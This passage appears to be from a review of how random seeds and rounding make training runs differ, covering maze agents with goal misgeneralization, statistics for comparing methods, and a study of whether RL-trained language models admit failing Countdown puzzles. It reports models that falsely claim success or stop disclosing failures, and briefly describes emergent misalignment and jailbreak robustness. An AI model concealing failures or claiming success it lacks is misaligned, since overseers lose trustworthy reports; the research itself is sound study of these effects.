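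One experiment compared ten runs that trained a drone to hover, five with the same seed and five with different seeds. Every saved model was tested on the same 20 episodes. The five runs that shared a seed had identical weights at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. The other five averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. All the spread therefore came from the seed, whereas the Breakout agents in Nagarajan and colleagues' study differed through rounding alone. *Memory or a Clock?* also reports identical weights when a seed was repeated on an ordinary processor.

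Being able to repeat a run exactly helps with debugging, but it does not make the result more reliable. Five copies of one run have a standard deviation of zero, which gives no information about how the algorithm performs with other seeds. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a fixed seed may favour some algorithms over others.

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, found that seeds mattered little in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. They trained four algorithms to reach goals in four simulated tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze or moving a cube with a robot arm, using 64 settings for each algorithm and task and five seeds per setting. The average variance in success rate between seeds was between 0.001 and 0.006, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.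 Some of this must be test noise, since testing an agent with a 50 per cent success rate on 50 independent episodes would by itself give a variance of 0.005.

The study by Töpperwien and colleagues doesn't show how much complete offline runs would vary. The fixed data may have reduced variation, since it breaks the loop in which early luck determines later experience, but the design also kept the runs close together in other ways. Training had four phases, and every run started each new phase from the same saved model. Only the last phase was measured, so the runs had just the last quarter of training in which to diverge. In that phase, the five seeds differed only in which data they drew and which goals they practised. The averages also include many settings that rarely succeeded, and for two of the algorithms the more successful settings often varied more.

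Models trained on the same fixed data can still behave differently. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a real robot arm to imitate recorded demonstrations. This is not reinforcement learning, but here too the agent has no influence over its training data. In one comparison, two models that differed only in their seed both usually missed the ball on the first grasp. One recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other did so in 2 of 20.

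### Equally capable agents that seek different objects

Most of the results above are rewards measured in the environment where the agent trained. The exceptions, such as Procgen and the grid worlds, mostly use new levels from the same generator, so they are in-distribution tests. These results show that some runs learn a task better than others, but not that equally good runs behave differently outside the training distribution.

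A high return does not guarantee the intended behaviour, even in the training environment. On Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails can get a return of about 130, more than PPO averaged in Henderson and colleagues' comparison.

Experiments in a simple maze provide good evidence that training runs can differ in how they behave outside training. This work builds on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which examined agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. In one of that paper's experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Agents trained with several different seeds generally chose the gem.

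Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze to cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Capable agents reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent sometimes walks over one object on its way to the other, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

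Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, preferences varied much more between seeds. Many agents preferred the green line, while others still preferred the gem, and most in both groups navigated as well as before. Each agent was tested on 1,000 levels, so test-set noise is far too small to explain the split.

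The likely cause is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red or the green channel, and training doesn't favour either one. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on this channel tends to choose the green line over the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly see the green line and chooses the gem.

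To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, trained another 100 agents and offered them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the colour channel explains much, but not all, of the difference between seeds. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

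The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is still a clear case of underspecification. The difference appeared only with certain new objects, and testing the agents with only the red line would have suggested that the seed made little difference.

Some behaviour was much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. With one case in 512, the true rate of such agents could be anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. The researchers found this agent by searching their results for outliers, so some unusual agent was likely to turn up. But its preference held over 1,000 levels, and an experiment with five or ten seeds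 would almost certainly have missed it.

Rare cases like this limit how well anyone can predict an agent's goals from its training procedure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts such predictions, using agents from more than 100 training procedures and over 250 unfamiliar environments. When the same procedure can produce agents with different preferences, as in the maze, the best possible prediction is a probability for each preference.

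## Language models after reinforcement learning: similar accuracy, different reporting of failure

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic and programming. The language model is the policy, and each action is the next word or piece of a word. The reward comes when the answer is complete and usually depends only on whether it is right. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, by Steven Feng and five colleagues at Stanford University and Anthropic, examines whether a model that fails to solve a problem says so, which this reward does not measure.

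### Countdown and a reward for correct answers

The main task is an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The model gets four numbers and a target, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the numbers, using each exactly once. With 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).

Feng and colleagues show how three failed attempts with these numbers ended. One answer stated that no exact solution had turned up. Another gave an expression worth 22 without comment. A third worked out that 18 − 5 − 3 is 10 and declared success, although it had not used the 19. Only the answer that reported the failure counts as disclosure. The disclosure rate is

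$$D = \frac{\text{failed answers that admit the failure}}{\text{all failed answers}}$$

leaving out answers that hit the length limit before they finished.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. Every reinforcement-learning run in the main experiment began from the fine-tuned model, which reported 68 per cent of its failures on the test problems.

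These runs used a version of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. The model writes eight answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight answers are correct, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every word in an answer with a negative one. Each update uses four problems, and a run has 300 updates.

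An honest admission of failure appears only in wrong answers, so this procedure discourages it. Even so, the average disclosure rate fell only from 68 to 63 per cent. Ten runs finished above the starting rate and ten below it.

### Twenty runs of one procedure

The 20 runs differed in their random seed, which set the order of the problems and the random choices the model made while writing. Feng and colleagues then tested each finished model on 20 problems, with 24 attempts at each. The solve rate, or share of correct answers, ranged from 34.0 to 49.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Disclosure of failures ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, and was almost uncorrelated with solve rate (−0.03).

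Each model failed on roughly 280 of its 480 answers, so sampling error in the disclosure rate should be about 3 points, far less than the spread between runs. On a broader set of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the solve rates was 4.5 points. Sampling error alone would produce that much variation, so the 20 models may have been equally good at Countdown.

Repeated runs can also agree closely in accuracy on other tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a model with GRPO three times, and the three runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks.

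The disclosure test could have exaggerated the spread in two ways. First, the researchers chose the 20 problems because the starting model failed on them and said so, although disclosure also ranged from 12 to 88 per cent on 80 problems chosen without this criterion. Second, and more importantly, their program detected admissions by looking for phrases such as "closest" and "unable to find", so a model that changed its wording could seem to have stopped admitting failure. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points. Some of the original spread therefore probably reflects wording, but the remaining spread is still more than twice the spread in solve rate.

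The runs diverged gradually. The standard deviation of disclosure was 6 points after 15 updates, 14 after 150 and 18.5 after 300. A run's rank halfway through barely predicted its final rank (correlation 0.14), so stopping at a different time would have changed which models looked honest.

### Other models and a second task

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, another algorithm and a second task, in which the model had to find the shortest path through a small grid with blocked squares. A valid route that was longer than necessary counted as a failure.

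| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure, range (%) | Solve rate, range (%) | Standard deviation, disclosure (points) | Standard deviation, solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90 | 34–49 | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90 | 38–49 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99 | 46–61 | 34.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77 | 15–56 | 28.1 | 12.2 |
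| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63 | 30–62 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, trained with PPO | 8 | 67–81 | 23–26 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

The contrast between similar accuracy and different reporting of failure is even sharper in OLMo-2-1B, which comes from a different model family, than in the original model. It is weaker at 7 and 32 billion parameters because the solve rate also varied widely. Those runs show that reporting can be unstable in larger models, but not that this happens while accuracy stays stable.

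The researchers prompted the 32-billion-parameter model to report failures instead of fine-tuning it on failure reports, so the instability does not depend on the 135 artificial examples. The phrase detector missed many of this model's admissions of failure. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate the range at 17 to 100 per cent.

The runs trained with PPO, an older algorithm that the researchers modified to make it more stable, all disclosed between 67 and 81 per cent of their failures. Disclosure still varied more than three times as much as the solve rate, but both spreads were small. The PPO runs also solved fewer problems, so it is unclear whether the algorithm made them more consistent or they had learned less. In tests with three runs each, Gemma-2-2B and a distilled version of Qwen-1.5B (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) did not show the large spread either. Three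 runs could easily miss it, but Feng and colleagues accept that it does not always occur.

It is also unclear how long the differences last. When the researchers continued three of the smaller Qwen runs to 600 updates, disclosure fell to 4, 0 and 0 per cent. Runs of this model may differ mainly in how soon disclosure disappears. But disclosure still ranged from 0 to 92 per cent across five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model after 600 updates, and was 87, 0 and 55 per cent in three runs of OLMo-2-7B after 1,200 updates.

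### Rounding errors and restarts

To see how small a change could make the runs differ, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the GPU grouped its calculations. Each update adds up contributions from 32 answers. The GPU can process these answers one at a time, in batches or all together, and the choice affects only the rounding.

| Answers processed together | Disclosure (%) | Solve rate (%) |
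|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 46.3 |
| 2 | 51.9 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 83.6 | 43.5 |
| 8 | 78.7 | 41.2 |
| 16 | 84.8 | 36.5 |
| 32 | 64.4 | 32.7 |

The disclosure rates in this table have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so rounding alone made the runs vary at least as much as new seeds did. As a check, the researchers repeated one configuration five times, and the results matched bit for bit. Switching from one type of NVIDIA GPU to another lowered the disclosure rate from 79 to 20 per cent, while the solve rate stayed similar.

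Each row in the table is a single run, and the order would probably change with another seed, so the table does not show that processing 16 answers together makes a model more honest.

Rounding can have such large effects because the model picks each word at random, according to its probability. A tiny change in a probability occasionally changes a word, and then the rest of the answer changes too. The next update trains the model on that different answer, which starts the same feedback loop that separates runs of simulated robots. In the rounding experiment, all six runs produced identical answers before the first update and diverged only afterwards.

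Runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved a run after 150 updates, including its weights, the optimiser's running averages and its place in the data. They then continued it ten times, changing only the random draws used to choose words. By update 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2 to 88.0 per cent. All ten continuations started from the same weights, so the initial parameters cannot explain this range.

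That was the widest spread in eight such tests, which split runs after 150 or 240 updates. Four tests tracked admissions and four tracked a meaningless sentence that fine-tuning had attached to failed answers. The median standard deviation was 10 points, a little over half the spread between complete runs. In the test with the widest spread, the solve rate also varied, from 46 to 72 per cent on 100 problems, which is more than sampling error would normally produce.

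### Where the report goes missing

A model might fail to report a mistake because it did not detect it, or because it detected the mistake but did not report it. To help distinguish these explanations, Feng and colleagues cut off failed answers just after the last attempt at a solution and had the models continue from there. Inserting a paragraph break, which is how failure reports began in the fine-tuning examples, raised the rate of reported failures and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 15.6 to 6.9 points.

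Adding a message that the attempt was wrong brought no consistent further improvement, but supplying the first two words of a report after the paragraph break raised admissions by another 14 points. The runs therefore seem to differ largely in how likely they are to begin a report. However, the models almost never put a paragraph break there themselves (the probability was below 0.1 per cent), so the test shows how they respond to an artificial cue, but not whether a model that did not report its mistake had detected it.

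### A phrase with no connection to failure

Admissions of failure might be unusually easy for training to change, perhaps because they lower the reward. To test this, the researchers put the phrase "Thanks for the question" at the start of half the fine-tuning examples, chosen at random from both solved and failed problems. The prompts did not indicate whether the phrase should appear, and it did not affect the reward. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across 20 runs.

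They then added a rule for when the phrase should appear. Every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples contained the phrase only after marker A. Reinforcement learning still did not reward the phrase, but at the end of training 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly and the other was over 99 per cent correct. Feng and colleagues conclude that a behaviour varies between runs when training only weakly specifies when it should occur.

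The rule also changed how much the model's answers varied. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the unmarked phrase in 49 per cent of its answers, so chance could favour answers with or without it. A model that always follows the marker never breaks the rule, so training cannot reinforce a rule-breaking answer by chance. This may be how a clear rule protects a behaviour, and it is compatible with the researchers' explanation.

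Other results show that the choice of sentence matters as well as the rule. In separate experiments, fine-tuning taught models to end failed attempts with a fixed sentence. "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf." appeared in 59 to 94 per cent of failures across 20 runs, while "Roses are red, violets are blue." appeared in 10 to 91 per cent. Both sentences had the same connection to failure, and neither had anything to do with arithmetic. The rates for two differently worded sentences that did admit failure also varied by different amounts, with standard deviations of 14 and 23 points.

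The downward pressure on admissions of failure does not explain the spread between runs either. One experiment removed the negative advantage from failed answers, but the runs did not become detectably more alike, and the solve rate fell by about 6 points.

### A penalty for drifting on failed answers

One remedy is to reward the model directly for admitting failure, but someone must know in advance which behaviour matters and be able to score it reliably. The model must also still admit failure sometimes, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never appears in its samples.

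Feng and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving away from the starting model on failed answers. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the probability that the starting model gives to a word and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the current model gives to it. The penalty for that word is proportional to

$$e^{r} - r - 1, \qquad r = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The expression is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the starting model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, then $r$ is about 0.69 and the expression is about 0.31. The penalty applies to every word of a wrong answer in the right format, but not to correct answers.

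| Setting | Pairs of runs | Standard deviation of disclosure without penalty (points) | With penalty (points) | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | 20 | 18.9 | 8.9 | −6.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, shortest path | 20 | 34.9 | about 10 | −8.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, Countdown | 19 | 28.1 | 9.0 | +6.9 |

The penalty cut the spread by half or more in every setting. (The figure of 18.9 comes from the same models as the earlier 18.5, with newly sampled answers.) But with the smaller model, the penalised runs solved fewer problems, and part of their greater consistency came from slower learning. After 150 updates, the unpenalised runs had about the same solve rate as the penalised runs after 300, and a standard deviation in disclosure of 13.9 points. Comparing runs with similar solve rates therefore still leaves about half of the improvement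 on Countdown.

The 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more problems with the penalty, and its average disclosure rose from 32 to 80 per cent. It still falsely claimed success in 14 per cent of its failures, down from 27 per cent. The gain in accuracy comes from one model on one task and may not carry over to others.

The researchers did not find a narrower penalty that reduced the spread without lowering accuracy. Penalising only the 16 word pieces around the point where a report could begin had no detectable effect on the spread. Penalising only the failed reasoning before that point reduced the spread about as much as the full penalty did, but also lowered accuracy about as much. The model must change that same reasoning to get better at Countdown, which may be why consistency and learning conflict.

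In runs that had used the penalty for the first 150 updates, keeping it on roughly halved the spread between later continuations. But when the researchers introduced it only at that point, the reduction was not statistically significant. Because the penalty holds a model close to its starting behaviour, it can preserve honest reporting only if the starting model reports honestly.

### Refusals and harmful answers

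Safety-related behaviour can be much more stable after other forms of post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that changing the seed for safety training barely affected which harmful requests a model refused, but a new pretraining run affected them considerably. Their models learned from examples and from preferences between answers, without reinforcement learning for correct answers. The examples showed directly what to refuse, so the result fits the idea that clear instruction makes behaviour repeatable.

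Harmful behaviour that arises as a side effect of training is harder to reproduce. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, using two seeds for each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed one with only a single seed.

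For those three models, the effect went in the same direction with both seeds, so the results do not clearly contradict each other. On Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger was significant. Someone who ran only one seed could have reported that these models were immune or that they were vulnerable, although two runs are too few to show how much the effect varies.

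### An effect that changed sign

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses three seeds to test whether a special reward makes a model's written reasoning matter more to its decisions. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation, reasons in writing, and then decides whether to speak or stay silent.

To measure how much the content of the reasoning matters, the researchers counted how many decisions changed when they cut off the second half of the reasoning, and how many changed when they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, cutting changed 27.7 per cent of decisions and filler changed 40.3 per cent. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that the model keeps its original decision more often with half of its real reasoning than with filler.

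The model was trained with GRPO under two rewards. One depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30 per cent bonus for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision.

| Reward | Dependence gap in each of three runs (points) | Mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6, −7.0, +11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0, +11.0, +6.3 | 8.4 |

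With the accuracy reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. All six gaps were still individually statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02). Each test covers many decisions by one trained model, so it does not measure how much results vary between runs. A researcher with one run of each reward could have found that the bonus raised the gap by 18 points or lowered it by nearly 5.

The means favour the bonus by 5.6 points, but a 95 per cent confidence interval based on the six runs extends about 21 points in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Mendi and Bent conclude that results vary more between runs than between rewards, and that such comparisons should count training runs rather than individual decisions.

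Three runs give an imprecise average for any behaviour that varies this much. If their standard deviation is $s$ and the results follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 2.5\,s$$

Disclosure on Countdown has an $s$ of 18.5 points, so the margin of error on the mean of three runs is 46 points either way, compared with about 9 for twenty runs. Three runs also estimate the spread poorly, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured value.

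Three seeds can be enough to compare two methods when the difference is large and the measure is steady. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods on average accuracy over 14 benchmarks. The new method led by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points in the three seeds, and the confidence interval for the mean lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points.

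Results from three seeds can agree on one measure and disagree on another, even for the same trained models. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a modified GRPO with the ordinary version on competition mathematics. When the models had one attempt at each problem, the modified version scored 0.1 points lower with one seed, 1.0 higher with another and 0.5 lower with the third. With 256 attempts per problem, it scored 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points higher.

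## How seed variance misleads comparisons between training methods

Papers that introduce a training method usually support it by showing that it scores higher than an older method on the same benchmark. When scores vary between runs, the new method can score higher without being better. Researchers can wrongly conclude that it is better if they compare single runs, report the best of several runs, or use error bars that include test-set noise but not seed variance.

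### Comparing one run with one run

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds. Variances add, so the gap between one run of each method has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. One time in twenty, the gap is larger than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 point, one of the two methods will lead by at least 2 points in about 16 per cent of comparisons.

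Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two systems that find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The usual score for this task is F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the real names it finds. The published F1 was 91.21 for Ma and Hovy's system and 90.94 for the system by Lample and co-authors. Ma and Hovy had called their improvement significant. Reimers and Gurevych trained Ma and Hovy's system 86 times and the other 41 times, changing only the seed.

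The reruns reversed the ranking, with medians of 90.64 for Ma and Hovy's system and 90.81 for Lample's. The ranges overlapped heavily, from 89.99 to 91.00 for the first and 90.19 to 91.14 for the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, comparing one run of each would put the weaker system first about 28 per cent of the time. None of the 86 reruns reached the published 91.21, so luck with the seed probably doesn't fully explain that score.

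Even the direction of an effect can depend on the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined methods that train a language model on its own answers. With one seed, a method that used majority voting taught the model to solve 20 of 175 problems, while the model lost the ability to solve 11. With the other two seeds, the model lost more problems than it gained (29 against 19, and 24 against 18). Another method, STaR, gained more problems than it lost with all three seeds.

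### Error bars that leave out training

Papers often include a significance test, but it usually accounts only for the choice of test questions. A common version uses the bootstrap to resample the questions, rather than the training runs, and checks how often one model still beats the other. This can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because another run of the same method might have produced a worse model.

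Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often seed variance produces a false winner. They trained one network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, changing only the seed, then randomly split the models into two equal groups and compared them as if they came from different methods. At the 5 per cent level, a sound test should find a significant difference in about 5 per cent of these comparisons. The table gives the results for five tasks, and its last three columns show the gap in F1 that identical methods exceed one time in twenty.

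| Task | False winners, one run each (%) | False winners, 25 runs each (%) | Chance gap, one run each (points) | Five runs each | Twenty runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5 | 4.7 | 4.32 | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| Names in German news | 33.2 | 4.8 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Names in English news | 31.0 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Phrase boundaries | 18.4 | 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
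| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7 | 4.7 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

With one run per method, the bootstrap test wrongly favoured one method far too often on every task. When Reimers and Gurevych applied Welch's t-test to the scores from 25 runs of each method, the false-positive rate fell to about 5 per cent. The published gap between the two name-finding systems was 0.27 points, well below the 0.83 that chance alone can produce on the same dataset.

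The rate of false winners depends on how large seed variance is compared with test-set noise. Runs differed more on the TempEval events than on English names, but test-set noise was also larger, so the gap had to be bigger to count as a win under the bootstrap test.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports error bars from both test questions and training seeds for the same models. It uses chrF++, which measures how closely a model's text overlaps with a reference text. The 95 per cent interval from the test questions was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.0. In a question-by-question comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was significantly better than one with 3 billion. In a comparison across training runs, its lead was still significant on another measure,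 BLEU, but not on chrF++. Three runs per model are too few to show that the two models are equally good on chrF++, but the evidence for a difference was weaker than the question-by-question test suggested.

### The best of several runs

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one run scores less than $x$ standard deviations above the mean, the chance that all ten do is $\Phi(x)^{10}$. This is one half at $x = 1.50$, where $\Phi(x)$ is 0.933, so the best run is above that point half of the time. Its average position is 1.54. The average is 1.16 for the best of five runs, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

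If a team compares the best of ten runs of its method with one run of an equally good older method, its method will appear to win ten times out of eleven, because the older method's single run has a one in eleven chance of scoring highest.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting the best seed instead of the average raises a model's score across 1,965 datasets. The score was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For random forests, which use randomness in training, the increase was 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with a hundred. These increases are in almost exactly the proportions expected if scores from different seeds follow a bell curve. Logistic regression, which gives the same model every time, showed no increase.

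A field can favour lucky seeds even if each team trains its model only once. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried 10,000 seeds on an image classifier and found a gap of nearly 2 percentage points in accuracy between the best and the worst. Major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, so researchers working on similar problems may together search through many seeds without intending to. Teams with lucky runs are more likely to report a record.

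*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) argues that a best score means little unless the paper states how many runs it came from. The expected best rises as researchers add runs, which favours teams with more computing power. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if users would also train many models and keep the best one, the method under test is "train $N$ models and keep the best", and a single best score is only one run of that method. They cite SUNRISE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose published results used the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game. Henderson and colleagues likewise criticise papers that select their top few runs. The BERT run that rivalled newer models was also the best of several hundred runs.

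Researchers can remove most of the upward bias by choosing the best run on a development set and reporting its score on separate test questions. This still does not reliably identify the better method. When Reimers and Gurevych did this with 50 runs from each of their two identical approaches, the bootstrap test found a false winner in 9 to 29 per cent of comparisons.

Development scores predict test scores poorly because a development set is a finite sample. Two models whose true scores are 80 and 76 per cent may both score 78 per cent on it by chance. Across the seven tasks, the rank correlation between development and test scores never exceeded 0.42. Among the 41 runs of Lample's system, the run with the best development score got only 90.31 on the test, close to the bottom of the range, while the run with the second-best development score got 91.00.

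### Three runs of one recipe in Greek

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. The models did not become more accurate, and for several weeks the researchers blamed the training data and built five more versions of it. Then they trained a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters three times using the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set the data order and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning added.

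The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, averaged over questions on mathematics, common sense and logic. The best and worst differed by 7.7 points, while the largest effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was 6.3 points. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

If the sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points is a 95 per cent interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 4.4 between the three runs. With that much seed variance, an error bar of this size around a single run's score would contain the recipe's true average only about half the time.

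The low score came partly from the model leaving out the requested final answer line, which it did on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails like this, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

Seed variance also makes it hard to show that a change has no effect. In another experiment, a model trained on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning scored 69.5 per cent, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selecting the data does nothing, but with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, two single runs are compatible with a true difference of more than 10 points in either direction.

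### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the seed variance and on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. If they train each method $n$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 90 per cent of experiments, the true difference $\Delta$ must lie another 1.28 standard errors above that threshold, because a value drawn from a bell curve falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean 10 per cent of the time. This gives

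$$\Delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For the Greek models, $\sigma$ is 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes $2 \times (3.24 \times 4.4 / 6.3)^2 \approx 10.2$, which rounds up to 11 runs of each recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 40 runs of each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the resources for either number of runs. Three runs of each recipe would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because $\sigma$ must be estimated from the same few runs.

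*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same calculation with a standard deviation of 5 points and an 80 per cent chance of detection, so 0.84 replaces 1.28. Detecting a gain of 5 points then requires 16 runs of each method. A gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points, which is typical of many published results, requires about 99.

The answer is only as good as the estimate of $\sigma$, and three runs give a very poor one. If $s$ is the standard deviation measured from $k$ runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value is

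$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values come from a standard table and are 7.38 and 0.051 for three runs. For the Greek models, the interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At one end of that interval, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take 3 runs of each recipe, and at the other end about 400. With ten runs, the true standard deviation is likely to be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured one, and with twenty, between 0.8 and 1.5 times. These calculations assume a bell curve, which may not hold if some runs fail outright.

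The number of training runs needed can also vary widely with the measure being compared. Ginjala and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to detect a change of 0.5 in the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among groups of speakers. They found that it would take 3 runs per configuration for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent, the last of which they describe as "more than anyone will train".

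One accuracy difference in the Greek study, found by pooling 15 earlier training runs, does stand out from the seed variance. Six runs had used only examples with written reasoning and averaged 73.6 per cent, while nine had gone on to a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversation and averaged 66.7. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 scores into groups of six and nine, and only about four of them give a difference this large (p = 0.0008). But the two groups had also used different versions of the training data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos swapped scores only between runs with the same version, just 16 arrangements were possible, and the real one gave the second-largest difference (p = 0.125). The difference is unlikely to be seed noise, but the data may have caused part of it.

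### Five vision-and-language models

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) used repeated runs to examine a dispute about versions of BERT that combine images and text. Published papers disagreed about whether single-stream models, which process the image and text together from the start, were better than dual-stream models, which first process them separately. However, those papers had trained their models on different data. The researchers pretrained five of the models ten times each on the same 2.8 million captioned images, then fine-tuned every pretrained model once on each of four tasks.

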